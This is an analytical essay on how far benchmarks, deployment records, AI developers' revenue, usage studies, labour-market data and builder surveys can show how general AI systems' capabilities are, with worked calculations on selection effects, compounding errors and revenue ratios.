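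Gans gives the example of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the safety limit is 6 metres, an engineer who averages the spans will approve the bridge, but the walker should refuse to use it. Likewise, in the model, a firm that goes by the benchmark adopts the AI once q reaches 1/(6λ), but its workers gain from relying on it for everything only once q reaches 1/(3λ). When q is between those values, workers are right to complain about the AI even though its benchmark score is good.

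Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80 per cent of the way on the longer ones. In this model, scaling up an AI reduces its errors everywhere but leaves it just as uneven. The position of each new pylon matters a great deal. On a ten-metre stretch, adding a pylon in the middle of the 8-metre span cuts the walker's average from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while adding one in the middle of the 2-metre span cuts it only to 6.6. The plain average falls from 5 metres to 3.3 in both cases, so a benchmark based on it would score the two improvements equally.

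The factor of two assumes that people build benchmarks by sampling one question per gap. A benchmark full of unusually hard questions could err in the opposite direction. The condition in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* is safer because it allows the result to go either way, depending on the firm's mix of tasks.

The model also leaves out much of ordinary work. It treats tasks as independent, so a mistake in one never affects the next, and it assumes that every answer is a single number, which is not true of most work. For judging general capability, the biggest omission is the source of the AI's knowledge. Gans puts everything that improves coverage into λ, including more training data, better document retrieval and fine-tuning for a particular field. A system could therefore have a high λ because it copes well with unfamiliar work or because its developer prepared it for each kind of task.

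### What a careful firm never finds out

Firm B's choice of tasks was sensible, but it makes the firm's record of little use for judging how general the system is. The success rate would be 92 per cent whether the system could solve every exception or none of them. This bias is called a selection effect, and it arises because firms deploy AI where they expect it to work. Surveying more firms like B would not remove it, because they have no evidence about exceptions either.

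Firm B would learn more by trying the system on one extra task that wasn't chosen for being easy. The system might handle 92 per cent of exceptions or only 40 per cent. The firm's existing record is equally likely in either case, so it doesn't change the odds between them. If the system failed on an exception picked at random, the odds would shift by 7.5 to 1 towards the lower rate, because the chance of failure is 60 per cent at that rate and 8 per cent at the higher one. A success would shift the odds by 2.3 to 1 towards the higher rate. If the firm tried twenty random exceptions and the system got eight right, the true rate would probably lie between about 20 and 64 per cent, a wide range that still excludes 92 per cent.

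The firm has to pick the extra task at random, or at least without regard to how well the system will do. Critics who search for tasks a system fails at are also selecting tasks by performance, but they favor failures over successes. Toby Walsh predicted that people would find trivial things Astra cannot do, and that might happen even if Astra succeeded at nearly everything.

Selection can hide improvement as well as weakness. Gans considers users who hand over only the tasks they have learned are safe. When a better model arrives, they keep avoiding the other tasks and so don't learn whether it can do them. He calls this the "abstention trap". If the next version of the insurance system solved 90 per cent of exceptions, Firm B would still send every exception to its staff. Some of the capability overhang that Zvi Mowshowitz describes could arise this way. The trap is weaker for tasks similar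 to those a firm already hands over, because an unexpectedly good result on one task makes people more willing to try similar ones.

In Gans's model, employees save effort by giving tasks to the AI, so they hand over some tasks on which the firm would be better off without it. Heavy use of a system therefore doesn't prove that it works well on those tasks. Usage records and success rates can be misleading in different ways.

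### Fifty steps at 98 per cent

Success on short tasks is also a poor guide to success on long ones. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and one error spoils the job. It will complete about 82 per cent of ten-step jobs (0.98¹⁰) but only about 36 per cent of fifty-step jobs (0.98⁵⁰). To complete 90 per cent of fifty-step jobs, it would need to get about 99.8 per cent of its steps right. A firm could therefore be pleased with an agent on short jobs and then find that it fails at most long ones of the same kind. Many companies have a person step in after a few steps, so their experience is mostly of short jobs.

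Real errors are seldom independent. Suppose nine jobs in ten give the agent no trouble, while in the tenth each step has a one in five chance of going wrong. The agent still gets 98 per cent of all steps right, but it completes 90 per cent of fifty-step jobs, rather than the 36 per cent it would complete if errors were independent. It fails almost all of the troublesome jobs, and running it again on them would hardly help. A firm whose jobs were all of that kind would see the agent fail almost every time.

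Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, found failures that clustered in this way. They tested models in a simulated online shop for computer parts, built by their company, Surge AI. The models acted as customer-support agents on 150 tasks designed by people with experience of such work. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40 per cent of them. Developers have released much stronger models since, so that rate is out of date, but the pattern of errors is still instructive. Weaker models put information into the wrong search field or skipped a stage of the plan. Stronger ones mostly failed to infer what nobody had stated. One customer asked for a refund because a child had used the family's card without permission, and mentioned that the package had just arrived. GPT-5 found the message but did not classify it as a return.

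If the agent or a checker repairs a share r of the errors before they do damage, the chance of failure at each step falls from 0.02 to 0.02 × (1 − r). Repairing half the errors raises success on the fifty-step job from 36 to about 60 per cent, and repairing nine-tenths raises it to about 90. In the simulated shop, a customer asked about graphics cards from Vortex Labs, which the database listed as "VortexLabs". Several models searched for the brand, found nothing and reported that the shop did not carry those cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the empty result was unexpected and searched by product name instead.

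But an agent cannot always recover so easily. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows as of February 2026. A second copy of the same model may share the first one's blind spot, in which case r is close to zero for the errors that blind spot causes. Some steps, such as sending a payment, are hard to undo even when somebody notices the mistake at once. An early error can also spread. One model in the shop looked up orders from 2024 although its instructions gave the date as September 2025. In a longer job, every later step would have used the wrong orders, and a person would have had to redo all those steps.

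The calculation therefore gives a different result for each firm, even if they all use the same model. The result depends on how long the jobs are, whether the difficult cases come in clusters, and how many errors somebody can catch in time, none of which can be worked out from a 98 per cent success rate per step.

### One task that holds up the job

The accounts system that still needs a clerk to check changes of bank details has a bottleneck, a single task that holds up the whole job. The economist Michael Kremer developed the general argument in his 1993 paper *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The Scaffold's *the work that remains* explains the name by recalling the space shuttle that was lost because one part failed, although nearly all the others worked. In Kremer's theory the qualities of the tasks multiply:

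value of the job ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The quality of each task, q, ranges from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. If an AI system does nine of a job's ten tasks at 0.99 and the tenth at 0.40, its average quality is 0.93, but the product of the ten qualities is only about 0.37. Perfecting the nine good tasks would raise the product to just 0.40, and if the system could not do the tenth task at all, the product would be zero.

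The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. He thinks most real production is like this to some degree. Multiplying the quality of each part is too harsh for some office work, since a memo with one weak paragraph still has some value. It fits contracts and tax returns better, because one bad part can make the rest worthless.

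Firms usually leave the tenth task to a person. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) points out that this person now has more time for it and may do it better. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the other 10 per cent, a remark Gans discusses in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. The firm's output could rise a great deal, and its managers could truthfully report a success, even though the AI still could not do the whole job. A competitor that copied the system without keeping a person for the tenth task would get a very different result.

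Bottlenecks also make adoption an uneven signal of ability. Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the return on automating the others, so firms may need to adopt several tools together even when the tools improve gradually. A small improvement at a bottleneck could therefore lead to many deployments at once, even if a large improvement elsewhere led to none.

The order of tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps and finds that the steps AI carries out tend to be consecutive. When the steps that suit AI are scattered through a job, firms use AI for fewer of them. A system may therefore go unused for a step it can do because the steps before and after it need a person.

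### Many successes and much preparation

Suppose one model succeeds in forty unrelated occupations, on tasks chosen at random. The random choice would remove the selection effect, so the result would be good evidence of breadth. It would still be weak evidence of transfer, because people may have prepared the system separately for each occupation.

They can do this through the practice environments that Patel and Amodei disagree about. One example, Surge's shop, contains records of customers, staff, products, orders and support tickets, along with tools for searching and changing them. Each task comes with criteria for success, and the software logs everything the model does. Ritchie and colleagues designed the shop both to test models and to train them by rewarding attempts that meet the criteria. With other sets of tasks, the same shop can cover recruiting, marketing and social media.

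A model that practised in a simulated shop and then did well on a real retailer's help desk would have transferred its skill from a simulation to a business. That is useful and not at all guaranteed, but it would not show that the model could take up work for which nobody had built a simulation. François Chollet argues more broadly in The Irish Times' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (2026) that current AI has many skills but no general intelligence. Developers add the skills by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, which works best where answers are clearly right or wrong.

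A deployment's success may also depend on custom engineering done after the sale. Engineers may connect the system to a customer's databases, write out the customer's rules, collect worked examples and route difficult cases to staff. Gans notes that skilled users learn to rewrite a task, break it up, add context or change tools until the model can do it reliably. Suppose an accounts system can complete its first customs declaration only after an engineer has split the form into thirty questions and supplied a table of tariff codes. The engineer has then done most of what was new about the task. Success with forty customers could therefore come from the model's adaptability or from the engineers' work for each customer.

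Mowshowitz replied to Patel that people also need long and expensive training, and that reply applies here. Nobody takes an accountant's years of study as proof that she lacks general ability. On this view, a model's training in practice environments is like her education, and custom engineering is like her induction at a new employer.

An AI system can need preparation for a new deployment and still carry over some of its ability, but the amount of preparation matters. An accountant's training still helps when she moves to a charity or takes over running a warehouse, and she does much of the adapting herself by asking questions and noticing what has gone wrong. An AI system might do the same, or it might need a new environment and new engineers for the warehouse. A list of successful customers is consistent with either possibility.

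The price of a deployment can be a misleading guide to whether its success will carry over to other kinds of work. A developer pays for a practice environment once and can then copy the trained model to every customer, so the cost of preparation per customer may be tiny even if each new kind of work needs a new environment. That would be an excellent business, but each new kind of work would still need just as much preparation.

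To separate the two readings, we would need to compare a system's performance in a new role with the preparation it needed. Suppose two systems both end up doing 90 per cent of the work in an unfamiliar role correctly. One gets 85 per cent right on its first day, with only the manual a new employee would receive. The other starts at 30 per cent and needs 400 hours of engineers' time. Their customers could publish identical success stories at the end of the year, but only the first system would have shown much transfer. A person given the same manual and role would provide a baseline.

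For the comparison to be fair, the developer must not have trained the model on that role, and somebody other than the vendor should choose it, or the selection effect would return. The model would also have to stay the same throughout, and the hours counted would have to include those of the customer's staff as well as the vendor's. A developer could run a small version of the experiment with Surge's shop by training a model on the support tasks alone and then giving it the recruiting tasks. Because the model would already be familiar with the shop's tools and records, success would show only that its skill transfers to similar work, but failure would be hard to blame on an unfamiliar setting.

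## Records of sales, usage and employment

In December 2025, Patel estimated that AI developers' revenue was roughly one ten-thousandth of what knowledge workers earn. The developers' revenue has since multiplied and Anthropic has published its accounts, so the ratio is worth recalculating.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that contains its prospectus, on 26 October, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. American rules require such a filing to include audited accounts for the full years, but the latest quarter can be unaudited. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96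 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes the third-quarter figure as unaudited.

Headlines usually give a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic's rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, which cites the company's disclosures. A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its booked revenue. Amodei gave Patel a figure of $9 billion to $10 billion for 2025, about twice the revenue in the prospectus, so he was almost certainly quoting the year-end run rate.

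OpenAI is still a private company, and most of its figures come from anonymous sources. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said on the record that it had ended that month with annual recurring revenue of close to $50 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives about the same figure for the end of November. The lower figure also fits better with OpenAI's reported revenue, because a $70 billion run rate means $5.8 billion a month, more than half of the company's revenue for the whole third quarter.

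| | Amount | Period or date | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, booked revenue | $4.59 billion | 2025 | Prospectus, full-year accounts |
| Anthropic, booked revenue | $16.96 billion | July–September 2026 | Prospectus, unaudited |
| Anthropic, run rate | $81 billion | 31 October 2026 | Company statement |
| OpenAI, booked revenue | $10 billion | July–September 2026 | Unnamed source |
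| OpenAI, run rate | $50 billion | End of November 2026 | Unnamed sources |

The two companies' figures are not quite comparable. According to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. The run rates add up to $131 billion, which is accurate enough for a ratio that Patel expected to be off by a factor of thousands.

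### Dividing by the wage bill

Knowledge workers' wages can be estimated from world output, the share of it that goes to workers, and knowledge workers' share of all pay. World output last year was $118 trillion, according to a World Bank figure cited in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that a little over 52 per cent of world output goes to workers, including the self-employed. Knowledge workers' share of that depends on which jobs count as knowledge work. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of occupations, a little under half of all pay goes to jobs in management, business, computing, engineering, science, law, media and office support. The world share is probably lower, because poorer countries have fewer office jobs, and 40 per cent seems a fair guess.

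knowledge workers' pay ≈ $118 trillion × 0.52 × 0.40 ≈ $25 trillion

revenue ÷ pay ≈ $131 billion ÷ $25 trillion ≈ 0.5%, or 1 part in 190

The ratio is about 1 in 140 if knowledge workers receive 30 per cent of all pay, and about 1 in 235 if they receive 50 per cent. Using four times booked third-quarter revenue gives a ratio of 1 in 230. The calculation leaves out Google, Microsoft and every Chinese developer, but together they would have to earn as much from AI as the companies counted to bring the ratio to one per cent.

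Patel is therefore still right that revenue is orders of magnitude short, though the gap is now a little over two orders of magnitude rather than four. If revenue keeps growing at roughly its present rate, it will reach in 2027 the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that he forecast for 2030.

It would be a mistake to read 0.5 per cent as the share of knowledge work that AI does. If AI does a piece of work for much less than a person would charge, a small amount of revenue can pay for a lot of work:

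share of work done = (AI revenue ÷ wages) ÷ (price of AI work ÷ wage for the same work)

If AI costs as much as the people it replaces, current revenue corresponds to 0.5 per cent of knowledge work. If it costs a tenth as much, the share is 5 per cent, and if it costs a hundredth as much, 50 per cent. We can rule out 50 per cent because employers would have noticed, but not from revenue alone. The formula also assumes that all spending on AI replaces work somebody was already paying for. Some of it surely goes on work that nobody would have done otherwise, so the share of existing work is smaller.

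### Why revenue can mislead in both directions

Competition keeps revenue below the value of the work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that in October the company released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume tasks such as invoice processing, at half the price of two others in its range. If a customer moves its invoices from one of those models to Terra, and Terra does the work equally well, the revenue from those invoices halves though the system is no less capable. PYMNTS also reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, only 8.5 per cent of its weekly users.

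Sales figures don't include the value of a developer's use of its own models. For example, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

Revenue can also overstate capability. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, the unit of text a model processes, so an agent that needs five attempts at a task can bring in more money than one that succeeds at the first. Mint reports that Anthropic traces between 5 and 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue to customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI developers that train their own models on Claude's answers. That is about $2 billion of the $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months. Any of that money that came from other developers paid for training material rather than finished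 work.

Trial budgets are harder to assess. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) points out that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending at any time. But the prospectus reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that for every $100 customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even though some of them have left. Firms do not usually spend nine times as much after a failed trial, so experimentation alone is a poor explanation of the growth. Still, a firm that expands a pilot from fifty people to the whole company could increase its spending that much before it knows whether the rollout is worth the money.

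OpenAI's prices may also be too low to last. It lost $10.9 billion from operations in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion. That loss includes the cost of developing new models, so OpenAI may not be selling its services for less than they cost to run. Still, some of its customers might buy less if investors were not covering its losses. This worry applies less to Anthropic, which lost $567 million from operations on much higher revenue.

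Over short periods, revenue can change for reasons unrelated to capability. In *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, Gupta reports that OpenAI mistakenly undercharged most users for its GPT-6.2 models when it launched them on 17 November. She also quotes Friar's claim of a $3 billion run rate for advertising, which Friar calculated from a single day, Cyber Monday. OpenAI's total run rate was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, despite new model releases in between, but few people would conclude from this that the models had not improved.

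A developer's revenue also depends on what its rivals are selling. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 per cent to 47 per cent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to users disliking several versions of Claude and partly to Astra, which impressed people. If customers leave Claude because Astra is better, Anthropic loses sales even though Claude can do everything it did before. Developers' combined revenue is therefore a better guide to the state of the technology.

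More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Revenue was still concentrated, with five unnamed customers supplying about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Having customers in many industries also doesn't show that the AI is used for many kinds of task, since an airline, a bank and a brewery all employ programmers and could all be buying the same programming tool.

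### What people use the systems for

Usage logs are more direct evidence of the tasks people use AI for. The largest published study of ChatGPT use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham, David Deming and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Language models sorted the messages, without any person reading them, by topic, by whether they concerned work, and by whether the user wanted information or wanted something done.

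By June 2025 about 73 per cent of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. Writing made up 40 per cent of work messages, and in about two-thirds of all writing requests people asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or criticise a text they already had. Only 4.2 per cent of all messages concerned programming. In 56 per cent of work messages the user wanted finished output, such as a draft or code, and in most of the rest the user wanted advice or information. These figures predate OpenAI's current agents and exclude business accounts, so they describe how the public used a chatbot in early 2025.

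The Anthropic Economic Index is Anthropic's regular study of how Claude is used. The January 2026 edition covers a million conversations from the Claude app and a million exchanges from businesses that connect Claude to their own software, all from November 2025. Claude matched each one to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what each occupation involves. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of the app conversations and nearly half of the business exchanges.

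By one measure, Claude is used across a wide range of occupations. Across all editions up to then, it had received requests covering at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 per cent of occupations, up from 36 per cent a year earlier. But a task counts as covered once enough people have brought it to Claude, even if they threw the answers away. The figure is therefore evidence of what people think is worth trying, which is related to breadth but does not show how wide a range of tasks Claude can do to a given standard.

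The index also separates conversations in which people delegate a task from those in which they work on it with Claude, by going back and forth over a draft or asking for an explanation. In November 2025, 52 per cent of conversations in the app were collaborative and 45 per cent were delegated. For business software, the September 2025 edition put the delegated share at 77 per cent. A higher share does not necessarily show more trust in the system's ability, because some software runs with no person present to collaborate, as when it sends a model 10,000 product descriptions to translate overnight.

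The January edition did measure success, as judged by Claude. Requests from business software succeeded half the time on tasks that would have taken a person about three and a half hours. In the app, the success rate was still half on tasks of about nineteen hours. The models are unlikely to explain the difference, since both groups used much the same ones. People in the app can split a long job into pieces and correct Claude along the way, and they tend not to bring it jobs they expect it to fail, so the nineteen-hour figure partly reflects how they use Claude.

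### Why programming takes such a large share

Heavy use of AI for programming may not mean that current models are better at it than at other work. In mid-2025, computing tasks made up more than a third of conversations in the Claude app, while programming made up about 4 per cent of ChatGPT messages. The two studies draw their categories differently, but nobody thought Claude was nine times as good at programming as ChatGPT. The gap mostly reflects who the customers were and what each company was selling them.

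*Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a profile that bdnews24 published the day after the listing, attributes the company's lead with business customers to its early decision to train models for coding. The profile treats this decision simply as good strategy, but it also bears on general capability. If Claude became strong at programming because Anthropic concentrated on it, that success is weak evidence that Claude would do well in a field Anthropic had neglected. OpenAI is now preparing models customised for cybersecurity and has a version of ChatGPT for investment banking and equity research. On Patel's reasoning about practice environments, this suggests that one model does not pick up each new field unaided, although customised products may also just be easier to sell.

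Programs are also unusually easy to check. A programmer can run the code and its tests, and often finds out within seconds whether it works. In Gans's terms, the tolerance for error is high because mistakes are easy to spot, so a model can be useful for programming at an error rate that would make it useless for writing to patients. Easy checking also helps AI developers train models, because they can automatically reward code that passes its tests. Since easy checking both encourages use directly and improves models' ability, this explanation is hard to separate from the one that models are better at programming.

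Finally, programmers may have been the first to try AI because they like new tools and seldom need permission to install them. If that were the main reason, their share should fall as other people catch up. The Economic Index of March 2026 provides weak evidence of this. The ten most common tasks made up 19 per cent of conversations in the app in February, down from 24 per cent in November, but part of the drop came from programmers moving to other Anthropic products.

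All four explanations are probably true to some extent, but they have different implications for the work that AI is not yet doing. If programmers simply adopted AI earlier than others, the models could already be good at accounting without accountants having found out. If AI took hold in programming because the work is easy to check, accounting may lag for years, because a wrong judgment about a tax position can take that long to discover. A log of programming requests would look the same in both cases.

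### Counting the firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, part of which is questioned every two weeks. From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in producing goods or services in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from under 4 per cent to between 9 and 10 per cent by autumn 2025. The Bureau then began asking instead about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 17 or 18 per cent.

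The series rises sharply in late 2025 because the wording of the question changed. The jump suggests that nearly half of the firms using AI did not think of it as part of producing what they sell. For example, a restaurant that writes its job adverts with ChatGPT would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Neither version measures how broadly a firm uses AI. A firm whose owner drafts an email with AI counts the same as one whose whole accounts department is run by AI. The survey also counts firms rather than workers, and most American firms are very small, so a low percentage of firms can employ a much larger percentage of workers. The series is mainly useful for ruling out extreme claims about capability. Patel's self-sufficient AI worker would have obvious uses in almost any business with an office, but by late 2025 about four firms in five reported not using AI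 at all.

### Freelancers

Most employers are slow to change their staff, for reasons that may be unrelated to AI. Clients on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, can change much faster. They hire for one job at a time, owe no severance pay and can try a chatbot before they post the job. If AI could do the work, demand for freelancers on Upwork should fall sooner than employment at a large company. Slow adoption is therefore a less plausible explanation for a small effect on Upwork.

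Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied this market in a June 2026 working paper, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they followed 49,610 freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They represented the content of each profile as a list of numbers, then measured how much the profile and the hourly rate each helped to predict whom clients would hire. They compared work highly exposed to language models, such as translation, with less exposed work, such as photography, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

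Demand in the exposed categories fell by about 7 per cent. A freelancer's profile, including education, work history and client ratings, became about 7.8 per cent less predictive of who got hired, while price became slightly more important. Cheaper freelancers won 3.2 per cent more contracts than expected from the earlier trend, and 7.9 per cent more in the last part of the period, from mid-2025 to early 2026.

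Freelancers' profiles probably became less informative because AI has brought weaker freelancers closer to the standard of stronger ones, giving clients less reason to pay for the best, rather than because ChatGPT was writing the profiles. ChatGPT's use could explain why clients stopped trusting freelancers' descriptions of themselves, but not why they gave less weight to ratings from earlier clients, which lost about as much predictive power (2.9 per cent) as the descriptions did (2.8 per cent).

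That would be a real effect of AI on skilled work, but it would come from freelancers using AI. If clients could get the same translation from a model without hiring anyone, we would expect demand to fall by much more than 7 per cent in over three years. The fall may understate how much work was replaced, since lower prices may have brought in new clients. The study is also limited as evidence of breadth, because an average over all the exposed categories could be due largely to translation and writing. Its exposure scores come from a 2024 paper in *Science* that estimated in advance which tasks a language model could do in half the time.

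### Payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for AI's effects on employment using monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In the first version of the paper, with data up to July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

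Rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom hit technology companies around the time ChatGPT arrived. To account for this, the three economists compared workers at the same firm in the same month, so that a general hiring freeze would affect both groups. This method cannot rule out a shock that hit only junior staff in exposed jobs, such as a firm's decision to stop training its own programmers. But the declines appeared in customer service as well as software, and mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them, which makes AI a plausible cause.

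The difference between age groups is the most interesting result for general capability. Young workers bring mostly what they learned from books and courses, and that material is also in a language model's training data. Experienced workers know things about their customers and colleagues that nobody has written down. If AI is replacing book knowledge but not this unwritten knowledge, the payroll data fit Patel's complaint that models do not learn on the job. The data also fit a more ordinary explanation, that firms find it easier not to hire a graduate than to dismiss someone with fifteen years' service.

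In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no average effect on earnings or recorded hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024. The workers came from eleven occupations exposed to AI, including teaching, accounting and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not. They could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their working time.

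These data describe the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 and are now out of date, but they still show that payroll records reveal little about the breadth of a system's capability. Many people in all eleven occupations used the same chatbots, which suggests that the tools were somewhat useful for a wide range of work. But an hour saved each week is too little to show up in anyone's contract, so a researcher with only the pay records would have concluded that the technology had no effect.

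Even whether wages rise or fall is a poor guide to what AI can do. SmarterArticles also describes a 2026 study of more than a billion job adverts by the consultancy PwC, which classifies occupations by how AI affects the expertise they require. Since 2021, advertised salaries have grown by 37 per cent where PwC judges that AI takes over the routine part of the work, as with radiologists, and by 26 per cent where it judges that AI takes over the expert part, as with software developers. If PwC has sorted the jobs correctly, pay has risen faster where AI can do only the easier part of the work. An economist who saw only the salaries could easily conclude that AI had not reached those occupations.

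### Revenue as a forecasting anchor

Some forecasters use AI revenue to estimate when AGI will arrive. They pick a level of revenue that AI could hardly reach without doing most human work, measure how fast revenue is growing, and project when it will reach that level. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, treats revenue as one of several bases for an estimate, although its model relies mainly on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI system can complete.

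The figures above are enough to try it. In the third quarter Anthropic's revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year before, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports, and OpenAI's was nearly three times as high. Together they grew about 5.6-fold. Recent growth has been slower. If OpenAI stayed at $50 billion throughout October, the combined run rate went from $121 billion to $131 billion in that month, a pace that would multiply it by about 2.6 in a year. The table gives the number of years from late 2026 until combined revenue reaches each threshold:

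| Growth per year | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6-fold | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3-fold | 1.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 2-fold | 2.9 | 6.3 | 7.6 |

The method can put AGI anywhere from early 2028 to the middle of 2034. Most of the table's range comes from the choice of threshold and the assumption about whether growth will slow, and revenue data cannot settle either one. Knowledge workers earn $25 trillion, and AI revenue would reach that total only if AI did all of their work at human wages. At a tenth of those wages, the same work would bring in $2.5 trillion.

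Sales are useful evidence of capability because a developer can train a model for a benchmark, but will find it much harder to persuade thousands of firms to keep paying for something that doesn't work. Sales also help test forecasts. No developer has sold a trillion dollars' worth of products in a year, so a forecaster who says AI will do most work by 2029 should be able to explain where the sales will come from in 2028.

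The weak step in the argument is inferring capability from revenue. Revenue can rise for years as firms find uses for existing models, without any gain in capability. A fixed revenue threshold could identify AGI only if prices and the lag in adoption stayed roughly constant, but OpenAI has been cutting its prices aggressively. Separately trained narrow products could also bring in a trillion dollars between them.

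The opposite error, in which sales records understate capability, may matter more to the AI Futures Project. In *AI 2027*, developers use their best models inside the company to speed up AI research, and the largest gains in capability come before customers can buy the result. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as describing much the same plan, with AI that improves AI at the core of the business. A system built that way could meet any of the definitions of AGI while its developer's revenue still came from an earlier model.

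## Surveys and case reports from companies

Revenue figures don't show most of the work a firm has to do before an AI system is useful. The people who build and run these systems know much more about that work. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked developers how much they let their agents do alone. They collected 306 survey responses and analysed the 86 that described a system in production or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 development teams at companies ranging from start-ups to global enterprises. The study ran from April to November 2025.

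### How far builders let agents go

In 68 per cent of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47 per cent it took fewer than five. People checked the output in 74 per cent. Respondents could skip questions, so the first two figures come from 60 answers and the third from only 31. Even with a random sample, the margins of error would be about 12 points on the 68 per cent and 15 on the 74 per cent, and this sample came from conferences, an online course and the researchers' professional networks. Respondents could also name several ways of checking, and about half used a second AI model as a judge, so many of the 74 per cent did not rely on people alone.

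The interviews are more informative about why builders limit autonomy. In 16 of the 20 cases, engineers had set the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent decides only how to carry out each stage.

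Teams told Pan and colleagues that errors became more common as tasks grew more complex, especially when an agent had to combine different kinds of data. Many teams had no test set that covered the work, so they needed experts to review the results. Old software and compliance rules limited what some agents could access. Feedback was often slow. For example, a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may first show up as a financial loss or a delay for a patient.

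A ten-step limit therefore reflects both how reliable the agent is and how well anyone can check it. Suppose a builder wants nine runs in ten to be free of errors, and errors are independent. A limit of ten steps would suit an agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and a limit of five would suit one that gets 98 per cent right. Few builders probably did this calculation, and some limited the steps for speed, but the short limits suggest that few trusted their agents to run for fifty steps. We can't tell whether they were right, because when a person takes over at step ten, nobody finds out how the agent would have done on the next forty.

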